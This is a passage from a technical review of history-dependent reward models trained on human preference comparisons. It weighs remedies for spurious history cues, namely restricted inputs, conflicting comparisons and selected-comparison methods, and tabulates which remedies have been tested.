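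Restricting the input also fails when the labels depend on what was removed, as they depend on the key flag in the key task. Before cutting an input, designers could show people pairs of clips with the same ending but different beginnings. If people's choices don't depend on the beginnings, cutting the input is less risky.

Collecting more varied histories breaks the correlation and keeps the information, but it requires more labels. The number needed depends on how often the cue and the causal feature point to different trajectories. Suppose people choose the trajectory with the causal feature 90% of the time, whatever the cue does. Pairs where the two features agree determine only the sum of the causal feature's weight and the cue's weight, w_x + w_z = 2.2. Pairs where they conflict determine the difference, w_x − w_z = 2.2, and the two equations give w_z = 0.

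The precision of that zero estimate depends mostly on the number of conflicting pairs. The standard error of w_z is about 0.5 with ten of them and about 0.17 with 100, however many other pairs there are. If only 1% of random pairs conflict, getting 100 conflicting pairs takes about 10,000 comparisons, while someone who can select or create them needs only 100. This is the reason to use methods such as IMPEC, which choose the comparisons to ask about, and to start some agents beside the key.

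Many possible cues don't necessarily require a huge number of labels. Ten yes/no history features have 1,024 combinations, and collecting 50 comparisons for each would take 51,200 labels. But if a simulator sets each feature by an independent coin toss, a much smaller dataset breaks the correlations between all pairs of features at once. The full set of combinations is needed only if the reward depends on arbitrary interactions among all ten features. On a real robot, setting the features independently may be unsafe or impossible.

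It therefore makes sense to restrict the reward model's access to history that people demonstrably ignore, and to widen the training data's coverage of history that sometimes matters. The two methods also work together. If the only history a reward model receives is a key flag, it needs varied examples of that flag, but not of every path the agent might have taken.

### Which remedies have been tested with history?

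Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from models that score a single state, each state in a set separately, or a text response.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested on a history-dependent reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Preference-trained rewards for simulated robots | No |
| Swapped contexts and rewritten responses | Preference-trained rewards for text | No, apart from using the prompt as context |
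| Ensembles | Preference-trained rewards for text | No |
| Invariance across environments | Text classification and rewards learned from demonstrations | No |
| Selected comparisons (IMPEC) | Preference-trained rewards in grid worlds | Only with history visible in the current observation |
| Keyframes | Policies that imitate experts | No |
| Shuffled frames and rewound videos | Models that estimate a robot's progress | Yes, mostly without human comparisons |
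| Restricted input | Reward models with and without memory | Partly, because the models also differed in design |

The progress models are the closest precedent for history cues, and their countermeasures work because frame position should not matter in most of the tasks. Event flags and learned memory states are harder to handle because the same input may be causal in one task and spurious in another. Combining stated reasons with deliberately conflicting comparisons looks promising for these inputs, because the reasons could help identify which events matter and the comparisons could be used to test whether they do.
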